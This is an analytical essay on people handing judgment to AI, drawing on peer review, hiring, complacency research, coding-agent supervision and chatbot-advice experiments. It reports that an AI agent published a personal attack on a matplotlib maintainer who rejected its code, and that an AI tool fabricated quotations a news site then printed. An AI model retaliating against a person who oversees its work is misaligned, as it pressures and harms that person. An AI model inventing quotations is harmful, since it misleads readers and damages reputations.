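Recht also reports that Mel Andrews, speaking at a conference, distinguished institutional complaints about peer review from epistemic ones. Institutional complaints include that the unpaid workload is heavy and that some researchers do much more of it than others. Epistemic complaints are about whether review actually filters out invalid papers. Andrews holds that supporters of AI reviewing conflate the two, and that a language model can't solve the epistemic problem because its text is only ever true by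 accident. Recht doesn't fully endorse this view.

If Recht is right about the system, "abdication" is a harsh word for what the 506 reviewers did, because the judgment they gave up hardly affected which papers got in. But his post gives no data to support his claim that acceptance is random. The decisions also matter to the people who receive them. A young researcher who had started out in India commented that acceptance at such a conference is still treated there as the highest honour, and that reading Recht's description left them feeling "broken". His objection also doesn't answer the organisers' narrower complaint that people had broken a rule they had agreed to.

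A conference that considers reviewing partly mechanical can openly delegate some of it to AI, as the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) did for its 2026 meeting. According to Verma, each of 22,977 papers received at least two human reviews and one from an automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5. About one in seven of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation, and more than half said it hadn't. Everyone involved could see which review was the AI's, and people still made the decision. Verma notes that the project doesn't show whether the human reviewers were also using AI privately.

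### A news story about an AI agent

In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article that contained machine-written quotations and was itself about a machine-written text. Unlike the reviewers at ICLR and ICML, its writers certainly believed the text they were judging was a machine's work, because they were reporting on it as such.

The case began when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code change proposed by an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent. The project had been receiving many poor contributions from coding agents, so it required a person who understood the change to vouch for any new code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes how the agent then published an angry attack on his character. 404 Media's *Ars Technica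 Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cautions that there was no way to tell whether an agent had acted alone or a person was pretending to be one.

Shambaugh recognised the contributor as an AI agent and made the decision himself rather than delegating it to AI. The decision was unusually easy because authorship alone settled it under the project's policy, but the manager has no such rule for haulage proposals.

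Ars Technica's 13 February article attributed several statements to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written, including one about how hard it will become to tell human intent from machine output. The site withdrew the article after he pointed this out. Its *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards".

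Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who wrote the article with a colleague, took full responsibility. According to his account in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, he was working from bed with a fever and tried to use an experimental AI tool to extract exact quotations from his sources. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words that he mistook for the original. He said that he and his colleague had written the article's text themselves. He no longer works at Ars Technica.

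Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools. He guessed, in a comment quoted by OSNews, that a chatbot couldn't open the page and produced plausible quotations instead. The blog was public, and comparing the quotations with it would have taken a few minutes.

Edwards knew that the attack on Shambaugh was supposed to be an agent's work, but he used an AI tool on a different text. He used it to copy quotations from a blog post that a person had written, and by his account he didn't ask it to assess the agent's text or write the story. This is closer to cognitive offloading that failed because nobody checked the output than to handing over the judgment. Like Skitka's students, Edwards made the error although he knew that such tools are fallible, since he reported on AI for a living.

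### Hiring and grading

Hiring managers say they can spot AI-written applications by clues such as American-style grammar and bland, impersonal language, according to Privacy International's *Job seekers flood recruiters with AI-generated applications*. In a TopResume survey described by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, nearly 20 per cent of 600 American hiring managers said they would reject a candidate who used an AI-generated CV or cover letter. In another survey, by the British job site CV-Library and covered by Startups Magazine, a quarter said they already disregard applications that appear AI-written.

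A recruiter who rejects an application because it seems machine-written still makes the decision herself, but she bases it on who wrote the text, which is a poor guide to whether the applicant can drive a forklift. If she has misjudged the style, she also rejects someone who wrote the whole application themselves.

Delegation is much more common in these surveys. IT Brief UK's *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates* (2026) reports a later CV-Library survey of 424 British recruiters and employers, in which 83 per cent used AI to speed up hiring and 28 per cent used it to manage large numbers of applications, but 35 per cent said AI tools were causing them to miss strong candidates. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring platform Greenhouse, told Fortune (2025) that employers feel overwhelmed by applications and can't tell which ones deserve attention.

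These figures don't show that the same recruiters do both. The quarter who discard applications that look AI-written may be the ones who still read applications themselves. The order may also differ from the manager's case. When software filters applications as they arrive, the recruiter delegates the first judgment before she reads anything, so she can't be reacting to the prose. To document the manager's behaviour in hiring, a survey would need to ask recruiters what they did with the last application they thought a chatbot had written, and whether they read it before using a screening tool. The companies behind these surveys also sell services to recruiters or job seekers, and the surveys rely on respondents' estimates of their own habits, which are weaker evidence than records.

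None of these surveys covers teachers, so they include no figure for grading. A lecturer's case would match the manager's only if she suspected that a particular essay was machine-written and then gave it to a marking tool, rather than running the whole class's work through the tool.

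## The view that people stop judging without noticing

The conference records show what reviewers submitted, but not what they were thinking. On one view, many people who leave a judgment to AI never decide to do so. They stop paying attention to a tool that is usually right, or they adopt its answer before forming their own. Either way, they still feel that they made the judgment themselves. The evidence comes from experiments with cockpit automation, coding agents and chatbots, which studied delegation and the checking that follows it but did not measure how well people detect machine-written text.

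### Watching a system that seldom fails

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a PC-based flight simulator in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automated routine that checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves.

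The researchers kept the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched it between the two levels every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant detection rate were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the difference to complacency, and presented the result as the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

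The effect disappeared when participants had nothing to do except supervise the routine. They caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, and did badly only when they also had to attend to steering and fuel. The constant condition also included people whose routine stayed at the lower level of reliability, which suggests that an operator can become complacent about a steady system even if it isn't especially good.

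Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias, like complacency, depends partly on attention, so a busy person may never take in the evidence that would have changed her mind. Other researchers had treated automation bias as a special case of decision bias, meaning a systematic error in how people choose.

Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, in teams as well as individually, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. These findings are the best support the older research offers for the view. If people stopped checking only because they were ignorant or lazy, training and experience should correct it.

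However, complacency might work differently with a long report or a computer program, because nobody can check either at a glance, as an operator can check a cockpit gauge.

### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied people supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes programs with little step-by-step direction. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least the basics of the programming language Python. Each did six short tasks, and in each task the agent wrote one function, a small part of a program with a single job.

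The researchers controlled what the agent produced. In two of each person's six tasks, the code was correct. In another two, it contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the task's automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained what was wrong. One silent defect was in a function that totalled what each club member owed. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who had paid a £20 charge and got a full refund would still have had a total of £20.

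The code had to pass the automatic checks before participants could hand in a task. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent about it.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, excluding one further attempt that had no usable result. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their final code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had missed or failed to fix a defect, they chose 4 or 5. Confidence was almost as high after a failure (an average of 4.12 in the first half of the session) as after a success (4.30).

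The time they spent differed much more. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. Part of that difference must be the time it takes to repair a defect once it is found, but people who handed in faulty code evidently felt ready to do so quite early.

Successful participants also spent about 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who failed. They may have been reading the code or thinking about what could go wrong with it. An observer could easily have mistaken the busier programmers for the more careful ones. Participants wore smart glasses and a sports watch, but neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably distinguished success from failure.

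Skill in Python helped. Advanced programmers resolved 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent. Those percentages are rough, because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The results fit the older finding about experts, since even the advanced group failed to resolve more than four defects in ten.

People who often delegated multi-step tasks to an AI agent were not measurably better at finding its mistakes than people who seldom did. Russell and colleagues' panel of heavy users, by contrast, was extremely good at recognising machine-written articles. Regular use may therefore teach people to recognise a machine's work without teaching them to find its mistakes, although the two studies used different people and different material.

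The overall rate of 28 in 71 could have been much higher or lower with a different set of six tasks. Nine of 12 participants resolved the defect about refunds, but only one of 12 resolved the defect in a timetable program that merged two classes if one began exactly when the other ended. Short exercises with planted defects also differ considerably from a real software project.

### Checks that could not find the defect

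In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did at least one thing the rules didn't require, such as running the code again or questioning the agent. In the other six, they passed the automatic checks and moved on, as most would have done if they had simply stopped judging. Dissanayake and colleagues used the recordings to determine how far each attempt got, and the 43 failures break down as follows.

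| How far the participant got | Failures |
|---|---|
| Used only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect and didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures involved checks too general to expose the defect. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the missing refunds unless the example included a refund that affected the result. Asking the agent to "check the code" left the agent to work out what might be wrong. One participant described copying in the instructions and asking the agent to handle the unusual cases, and another had the agent write the tests and then ran them. A third noticed that the supplied example never mixed capital and small letters, although the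 requirements mentioned them. When that participant tried mixing them, the code failed.

These results support a modified version of the view. Most participants kept doing things that felt like checking, but they did not ask how this particular piece of code could be wrong. The manager might likewise ask her chatbot whether it was sure and reread its two minor concerns. She would learn nothing about the invoices from either step, but she could approve the proposal feeling that she had been careful.

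The results are harder to explain by complacency alone. Participants in the 1993 experiments did well when they had only one thing to watch. The programmers also had one job at a time, but they still failed to resolve most of the silent defects. This is probably because programmers notice a missing refund only if they think to test for it, which takes knowledge as well as attention. That would also explain why skill in Python made a difference.

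The agent also did not have a good record during the session, since its first version was wrong in four of the six tasks. Participants may not have known this, because silent defects look like successes. But if they trusted the agent because they thought it was usually right, most of that trust must have come from other tools they had used.

### Checking after a visible failure

A visible failure ought to make people more careful. In the interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the main study, one person recalled an AI citing an article that didn't exist, and said that finding this out "snapped me out of it". The order of the programming tasks let the researchers examine how long such an effect lasts.

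Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. One task that seemed to go well may have been enough to make them relax again.

The researchers call this finding suggestive. It would be important if it held up, but only six participants produced all 11 attempts in the smaller group. A test that treated each participant as one unit put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at 0.046, just under the usual limit of 0.05. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The two groups add up to 13 successes in 35 attempts, while the paper's overall rate of 40 per cent for silent defects that followed a visible failure implies 14. One more success in the smaller group would double its rate.

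They also found no general benefit from seeing a failure. Participants resolved 39 per cent of silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40 per cent of those that came after it.

Participants' improvement was more clearly associated with learning their results. After three tasks, the researchers showed them how their solutions had done, and the rate of resolved defects then rose from 10 in 36 to 18 in 35. Participants made additional checks about as often as before, in roughly 92 per cent of attempts, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. One participant, who had expected to do well on all three tasks, began to suspect a trap after learning that one had failed. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since everyone had also spent longer with the tasks by then.

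Their average confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though they had just learned that a finished solution could be wrong.

### Adopting the chatbot's answer

A person's attention can drift from a task only after they have begun to supervise it. Shaw and Nave study something that can happen earlier, when a fluent answer arrives before the person has worked one out. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total, including a small extra group online.

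All participants answered seven short puzzles that tempt people into a particular mistake. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 seems right. Some participants had a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the rest, each with a short, confident explanation.

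In the first experiment, 359 people solved puzzles in a laboratory. The 121 who had no chatbot answered 45.8 per cent correctly. The other 238 answered 71.0 per cent correctly when their chatbot was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they never opened the chatbot. When they did consult it, they followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time if it was right and 79.8 per cent if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but not much.

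Commentators tend to repeat the 79.8 per cent figure, but it probably exaggerates how much thinking the chatbot replaced. The chatbot's faulty answer was always the one people are tempted to give on their own. A participant who thought about the bat and ball, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having followed faulty advice, even though she had made the mistake herself. Shaw and Nave classify such cases as cognitive surrender because they have no record of what participants thought before opening the chat.

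The comparison with people who had no chatbot avoids this problem, because the researchers assigned the groups at random. Faulty answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent. If the chatbot made no difference when people didn't open it, the whole fall came from the 52.8 per cent of faulty trials on which they opened it. Dividing 14.3 by 0.528 gives about 27, so for every 100 times people consulted a faulty chatbot, they gave roughly 27 fewer correct answers than they would have without it. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway. The effect is still large, given that nobody had to use the chatbot.

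People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, at 77.0 per cent on average compared with 65.3 per cent without it. Some of this 11.7-point increase was reasonable, because people with the chatbot got about 51 per cent right, averaged over accurate and faulty trials, some 5 points more than people without it. Both groups were overconfident, and the chatbot widened the gap between confidence and accuracy.

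Stronger evidence for this view is that confidence didn't fall significantly as the number of faulty answers increased. People who happened to get five bad answers out of seven were about as sure of themselves as people who got two. If they had been judging each answer as it came in, those who got more bad ones should have had more doubts.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. In the combined data, people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less affected by whether the chatbot was right.

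### Time limits, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 people a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. If surrender happens when people have no time to think, a time limit should produce more of it. The limit made the puzzles harder, lowering accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent on the one puzzle that each person had to do without the chatbot. But people with the limit opened the chatbot slightly less often than the others (49.9 per cent of trials, compared with 53.9) and followed its faulty answers about as often (72.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.6).

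Opening a chat window uses up some of the 30 seconds, which may have discouraged people from opening one. The data from all three experiments show some sign that people under time pressure were less likely to reject a faulty answer and replace it with the right one. But people with no time limit also followed faulty advice about three times in four, so lack of time can't be the main reason for surrender in these experiments.

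The second experiment also separated people who used the chatbot at least twice from the 170 who used it once or never. Without a time limit, the regular users got 80.0 per cent right when the chatbot was accurate and 20.4 per cent when it was faulty. The others did about as well as people with no chatbot.

The third experiment tested whether people would think harder if they had a reason to. Of 450 people online, 238 received 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry into a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people without pay or feedback. They also followed accurate advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of all advice.

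Pay and feedback helped people but did not remove the effect. Participants given both got 64.2 per cent right when they worked unaided and 45.5 per cent right when the chatbot was faulty, even though they were losing money and had evidence that it made mistakes.

Because participants got the pay and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which worked. If money alone was enough, people had presumably been able to judge all along and hadn't thought it worth the effort. If they needed the feedback, they may not have realised that they were following bad advice. Shaw and Nave could have separated the two effects by giving some people only the money and others only the feedback.

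### Film questions that the model gets wrong

An obvious objection to Shaw and Nave is that people follow chatbots because chatbots are usually right. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that Valerio Capraro, Chiara Marcoccia and Walter Quattrociocchi tried to rule this out by choosing questions that AI models tend to get wrong. They asked people about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and gave them access to Step 3.5 Flash, a model that usually got these questions wrong.

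Without AI, people said "I don't know" 44 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of their answers were correct. With AI available, those figures fell to 3 and 9 per cent, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. Some people who would have answered correctly on their own asked the AI and ended up wrong. When the researchers paid for good answers, the share of "I don't know" rose only to 8 per cent and accuracy to 16 per cent.

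The fall in "I don't know" answers adds to the evidence from the puzzle experiments. To say "I don't know", a person has to consider what she remembers and find it insufficient, and people seem to have skipped that step. Capraro worries most about children, who may get used to these systems before they learn to recognise the limits of their own knowledge.

A less alarming reading is that participants treated the model like an open reference book. People have little reason to say they don't know something when they can look it up. The researchers chose the model because it was unreliable on these questions, so trusting it was a mistake, but the design didn't make that mistake obvious. Relying on the model would be unreasonable only if participants knew it was unreliable or had good reason to suspect it. Many people have learned that chatbots answer factual questions well and have never tested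 one on football kits.

People's confidence is harder to justify on that reading. Someone relying on a source she hasn't tested might reasonably give its answer, but she has little reason to be 76 per cent sure of it.

### What people notice about their own checking

The claim that people stop judging without noticing is the least well supported part of the view. Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several were aware that they were judging less. One admitted to not checking, knew this was bad, and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another described deliberately engaging less when a task wasn't worth the effort. In the later programming study, a participant said the tasks had felt low-stakes and so hadn't seemed worth much checking.

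Others gave accounts closer to this view. One said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several noticed the problem only when an output turned out to be wrong. The researchers conclude that awareness varies with the situation, so the same person may choose not to check one piece of work and fail to notice that she hasn't checked another.

Interviews probably undercount the unnoticed cases. The researchers asked people to recall times when they had accepted an AI's output without evaluating it carefully, but people can't recall lapses they never discovered. If the manager's haulage contract turns out reasonably well, she will have no reason to remember approving it as anything but her own decision.

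The ratings from the programming study are more useful, because the researchers could compare them with what people did. After each task, participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. When they spent longer on a task or ran the code more often than they usually did, they tended to rate themselves as more thorough, although the relationship was weak. Their ratings averaged 4.14 when they resolved a silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Of the sixteen people who resolved only one of their two silent defects, ten rated themselves as more thorough on that one.

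People had some sense of when they had checked less, yet their confidence in the code stayed nearly the same. They seem not to have concluded that a less thorough check should leave them less certain. This fits both the interviews and the ratings. A person can know that she skimmed a recommendation and still believe it is right, particularly if it reads well and nothing has gone wrong yet. The view that people stop judging without noticing is therefore right that they miss the risk of error, but it overstates how unaware they are of checking less.

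Whether people notice that they have stopped judging affects whether the behaviour counts as abdication. It is easier to excuse someone who didn't know she had stopped than someone who knew and carried on. The manager who approved the proposal within seconds of receiving a summary could hardly have believed that she had examined the invoices, though she might honestly have believed that they didn't need examining.

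### Knowing that a machine wrote it

The programmers knew that an agent had written the code because they had asked it to. The people solving puzzles knew when an answer came from the chatbot, and the puzzles weren't machine-written texts sent to them for approval. Because everyone knew what the machine had produced, the experiments can't show whether recognising machine-written text makes a person more or less likely to delegate the next step. They do show that people can know a machine produced something and still accept it.

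The manager dealt with two pieces of machine-written text, her colleague's report and her own chatbot's assessment of it. The experiments resemble what she did with the assessment. Her response to the report fits the view less well, because she was attentive enough to recognise the prose as machine-written half a page in. A defender of the view could answer that people can recognise a familiar style without effort, while hardly thinking about the content. That is plausible, and the readers in Russell and colleagues' study did identify authorship without assessing accuracy, but nobody has tested it in people who then had to make a decision.

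Accepting an answer is also different from asking for one. The participants in the 1993 experiments didn't choose to have automation, and the programmers had to use the agent. Shaw and Nave let people choose, and their participants opened the chatbot on only a little over half of the trials. People with more trust in AI opened it more often, and in the first experiment those who enjoyed effortful thinking opened it less. These differences look more like preferences than lapses of attention.

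The manager, too, had to copy nine pages into a chat window and type a question before she had a recommendation to accept. Drifting attention and a ready-made answer can explain why she didn't open the invoices after reading the recommendation, but they explain much less well why she asked the chatbot at all. She may have asked simply because she expected it to save her an afternoon.

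## The view that delegating is a sensible use of effort

On this view, saving time is a good reason to use AI, and people who leave a judgment to it are often putting their effort where it does the most good, even if they never work that out explicitly. Someone who checked every document closely would finish very few, and many of the checks would find nothing. The evidence, which comes from puzzles, peer review and coding agents, covers delegation and the quality of the resulting judgments. None of it measures whether people had first detected machine-written text.

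### When a check is worth its cost

Someone who has an answer from an AI tool can accept it straight away or check it first. Checking pays when

p × q × L > c

Here p is the chance that the answer contains an error, q is the chance that a check would catch the error, L is the loss if the error gets through, and c is the effort the check takes. The left-hand side is the average loss a check prevents.

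Suppose an office worker has a chatbot draft price quotations for customers. In this invented example, 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and she catches 40% of those errors by reading the drafts through. Each error that reaches a customer costs the firm $500, and each reading takes $10 worth of her time. Over 100 drafts, she would on average spend $1,000 worth of time reading and catch two of the five errors, saving the firm $1,000, so she would break even.

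If the firm switches to a better model that makes an error in one draft in 50, each reading saves only $4 on average and still costs $10. If the model stays the same but a less experienced colleague reads the drafts and catches only two errors in ten, each reading saves $5. In both cases the firm would do better to send the drafts unread. The core of the argument for delegation is that there are fewer errors to find as models improve, and that people who are poor at finding them add little by looking.

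A larger loss has the opposite effect. Suppose a bad haulage contract would cost the manager's company $50,000 and an afternoon with the invoices would cost $200. With the original values of p and q, the afternoon would save $1,000 on average, and it would be worthwhile as long as the chance of an error was at least one in 100. She could therefore accept the rule and still conclude that she should have opened the invoices.

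The rule is also easy to misuse, because q depends on how hard the person looks. In the quotation example, a glance that costs $2 and catches one error in 20 saves only $1.25, so it isn't worth doing. Comparing the draft with the price list might cost $15 and catch eight errors in ten, which would save $20. Someone who only glances could conclude from her poor results that checking is pointless, when she needs a better check. The rule also leaves out false alarms, where the checker "corrects" something that was right, which make checking less worthwhile.

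### How accurate the AI has to be

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people got 71.0 per cent of puzzles right with an accurate chatbot, 31.5 per cent with a faulty one and 45.8 per cent with none. Those figures offer a way to estimate when access to an AI helps at all. Let r be the share of puzzles on which the chatbot is right. Access makes no difference to average accuracy when

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r) = 45.8

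This simplifies to 39.5r = 14.3, so r is about 0.36. Access to a chatbot raises people's average accuracy if the chatbot is right more than 36 per cent of the time, even though they follow much of its bad advice.

The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way however reliable the chatbot was, but Shaw and Nave tested only one that was right about half the time. People with a more reliable chatbot would probably open it more often and question it less, so they would gain more from its right answers and lose more from its wrong ones. At the extreme, a person who copies every answer is right exactly as often as the chatbot and breaks even when its accuracy matches her own 45.8 per cent, so even then the threshold rises by only about ten points.

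The accuracy an AI needs to be worth copying is much higher for someone who is good at the task. An accountant who gets 95 per cent of her decisions right would make more mistakes by copying any AI with a lower score. The calculation also counts every mistake equally, whereas a business may care far more about one large error than about twenty small ones.

### Claude's reviews and paid experts' reviews

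Delegation is easiest to defend when the AI does the work better than the person would. King and Worthington (2026) argue in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that this is already true of academic peer review. They compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers with reviews of the same papers by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gets outside experts to comment on a draft before its author submits it to a journal. The service pays its reviewers well and asks them to read the entire paper. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88 per cent rated the quality of their review as high or very high. In one condition, Claude had the manuscript and the same guidelines as the human reviewers. In the other, it had a prompt written specially for it and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

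OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared each pair of reviews without being told which was which, and chose Claude's every time. Times Higher Education's *AI article review 'better than humans at their best'* reports that the AI reviews had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods, theory and the paper's weaknesses. Three former journal editors also compared pairs of reviews. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments and didn't know that either review came from a machine.

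King and Worthington also checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and found that the AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. Turner adds that the AI reviews kept their advantage among reviews of similar length, and when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. King told Times Higher Education that he and Worthington had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and that rapidPeer will now have to change what it does. The result is somewhat more credible because it ran against their interests.

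In *The Machine Starts*, Musgrave guesses that a rapidPeer review costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, while a language model's costs cents. He criticizes the paper but calls the economic argument "close to irrefutable".

### What the comparison leaves open

Musgrave objects that the judges did not have the papers, so they could assess how a review was written but not whether its criticisms were good. This is partly right, since the first version of King and Worthington's paper shows that GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking from the reviews alone. Musgrave also says, mistakenly, that King and Worthington did not test for a preference for AI style. They tested for it by rewriting the human reviews.

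Erz (2026) lists other criticisms in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. A language model drew up the dimensions for comparing the reviews, and the researchers did not check these against dimensions devised by people. The editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. He adds that nearly all the papers were quantitative, although King and Worthington describe a wide range that included purely qualitative studies. Erz still believes language models are excellent at reviewing, and runs his own papers through one before showing them to colleagues.

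The biologist Heng Li is more sceptical. In his blog post *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), he argues that a GPT model is a poor judge of Claude's work because AI models think alike, and so may make the same errors. He also doubts that editors can judge the scientific depth of a review unless they read the paper as closely as its author or a dedicated reviewer would.

Li mainly objects to what happens after the review. Journals usually require authors to answer every comment, and he has seen an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing. An author may spend a week answering a long list of minor criticisms that took the reviewer no effort to produce. Li found no study that tested AI reviews in an ordinary cycle of review and reply. The checking rule has a gap here, because it covers the burden on the person who decides whether to check but doesn't specify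 who bears the loss.

Experts who judge individual criticisms have given AI a narrower lead. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which scientists assessed every item in a set of human and AI reviews. GPT-5.2's full reviews matched or exceeded those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers and fell short on the rest. That is an impressive result for a model older than the one King and Worthington used.

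The objections weaken the claim that AI reviews show better judgment more than they weaken the claim that AI reviews misdescribe papers less often. Neither claim covers the decision to publish. Reviewers following the rapidPeer guidelines are not supposed to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal, and King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers. The results are more reassuring for a lecturer who wants a list of problems in an essay than for a manager who wants to know whether to sign a contract.

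### The survey at AAAI-26

The AAAI's 2026 conference openly added an AI review to the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and senior committee members, who rated human or AI reviews on a scale from −2 to 2.

AI reviews scored better on six of nine criteria. Their largest leads were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that people hadn't considered (0.61). Respondents also thought that AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors, by 0.22. The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI was weak at judging a paper's novelty and significance. Li cites these complaints in support of his own view, but the ratings are hard to reconcile with his conclusion that authors and reviewers generally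 prefer human reviews.

Participation was voluntary, and authors returned 2,500 questionnaires about human reviews but only 575 about AI reviews, so people with strong opinions may have affected the comparison. Authors also viewed AI reviews more favourably than committee members did. An author may value a long list of possible improvements, while a committee member has to read the list and work out which items matter.

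Of the reviewers and senior committee members, 46.6 per cent agreed that the AI had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 per cent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These answers favour using both AI and human reviewers. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so AAAI delegated part of the analysis and left the verdict to people.

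Biswas and colleagues also compared how many errors two kinds of AI review caught, using papers from the previous year's conference in which a language model had planted 783 errors. Reviews produced from a single request caught 43 per cent. The full system, which examined each paper in several stages, ran code and criticised its own draft, caught 64 per cent. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76 per cent, and worst on errors about a paper's significance, at 45 per cent. A language model decided whether each review had caught the error, so these figures are approximate.

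A busy reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot probably gets something closer to the 43 per cent. Reviews from ordinary practice look much less impressive than those in the comparisons. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) describes a study by the editors of *Organization Science*, who ran a detector on more than 10,000 reviews. They found that over 30 per cent of reviews now involved some AI, and that these were harder to read and discussed data less. The reviewers who used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the study is a reason to be cautious about applying King and Worthington's results to reviews that a hurried person gets by asking one question.

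Delegation can do harm even when the answer is right. The *Journal of Clinical Investigation* still bans reviewers from using AI. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives confidentiality as the first reason, since a reviewer who uploads an unpublished manuscript shares it with the company that runs the tool. The checking rule doesn't cover this harm, because checking the answer afterwards doesn't undo the upload. Similarly, the manager may have disclosed a contractor's prices when she pasted in the haulage report.

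### What a person adds

Even if AI is better on average, a person and an AI together might be better still, provided they make different mistakes. However, in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, mostly with systems that predate today's chatbots, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better.

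A newer experiment used a more capable model and a wider range of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. The tasks included reading long documents, checking facts and detecting deception. The researchers excluded one group of questions that was too easy for the model. On the rest, the model got 68.9 per cent right, and a majority vote of the people got 49.9 per cent.

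The researchers then chose the human or the AI answer to each question according to how confident each side was. This raised accuracy by 0.4 points, to 69.3 per cent. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9 per cent of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing would have reached about 78 per cent. The researchers' method fell well short of that, largely because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

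In another part of the study, Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers to 191 questions on which it was least confident, with a short explanation of each answer. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, while the AI alone scored 37.7 per cent. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People therefore improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers and seldom by catching its mistakes.

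A defender of delegation could fairly argue that those people added little, since they spent time on each question and scored only 0.6 points higher than the AI. But they weren't experts, and everything they needed was supposed to be in the question or in general knowledge. The manager knows about the Saturday deliveries, which no model could learn from the report. The results are a poor guide to cases of abdication because they apply best to people who know less than the AI about the matter at hand.

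The case against human checking is even clearer for coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says users approve 97 per cent of these requests. In the new mode, an AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

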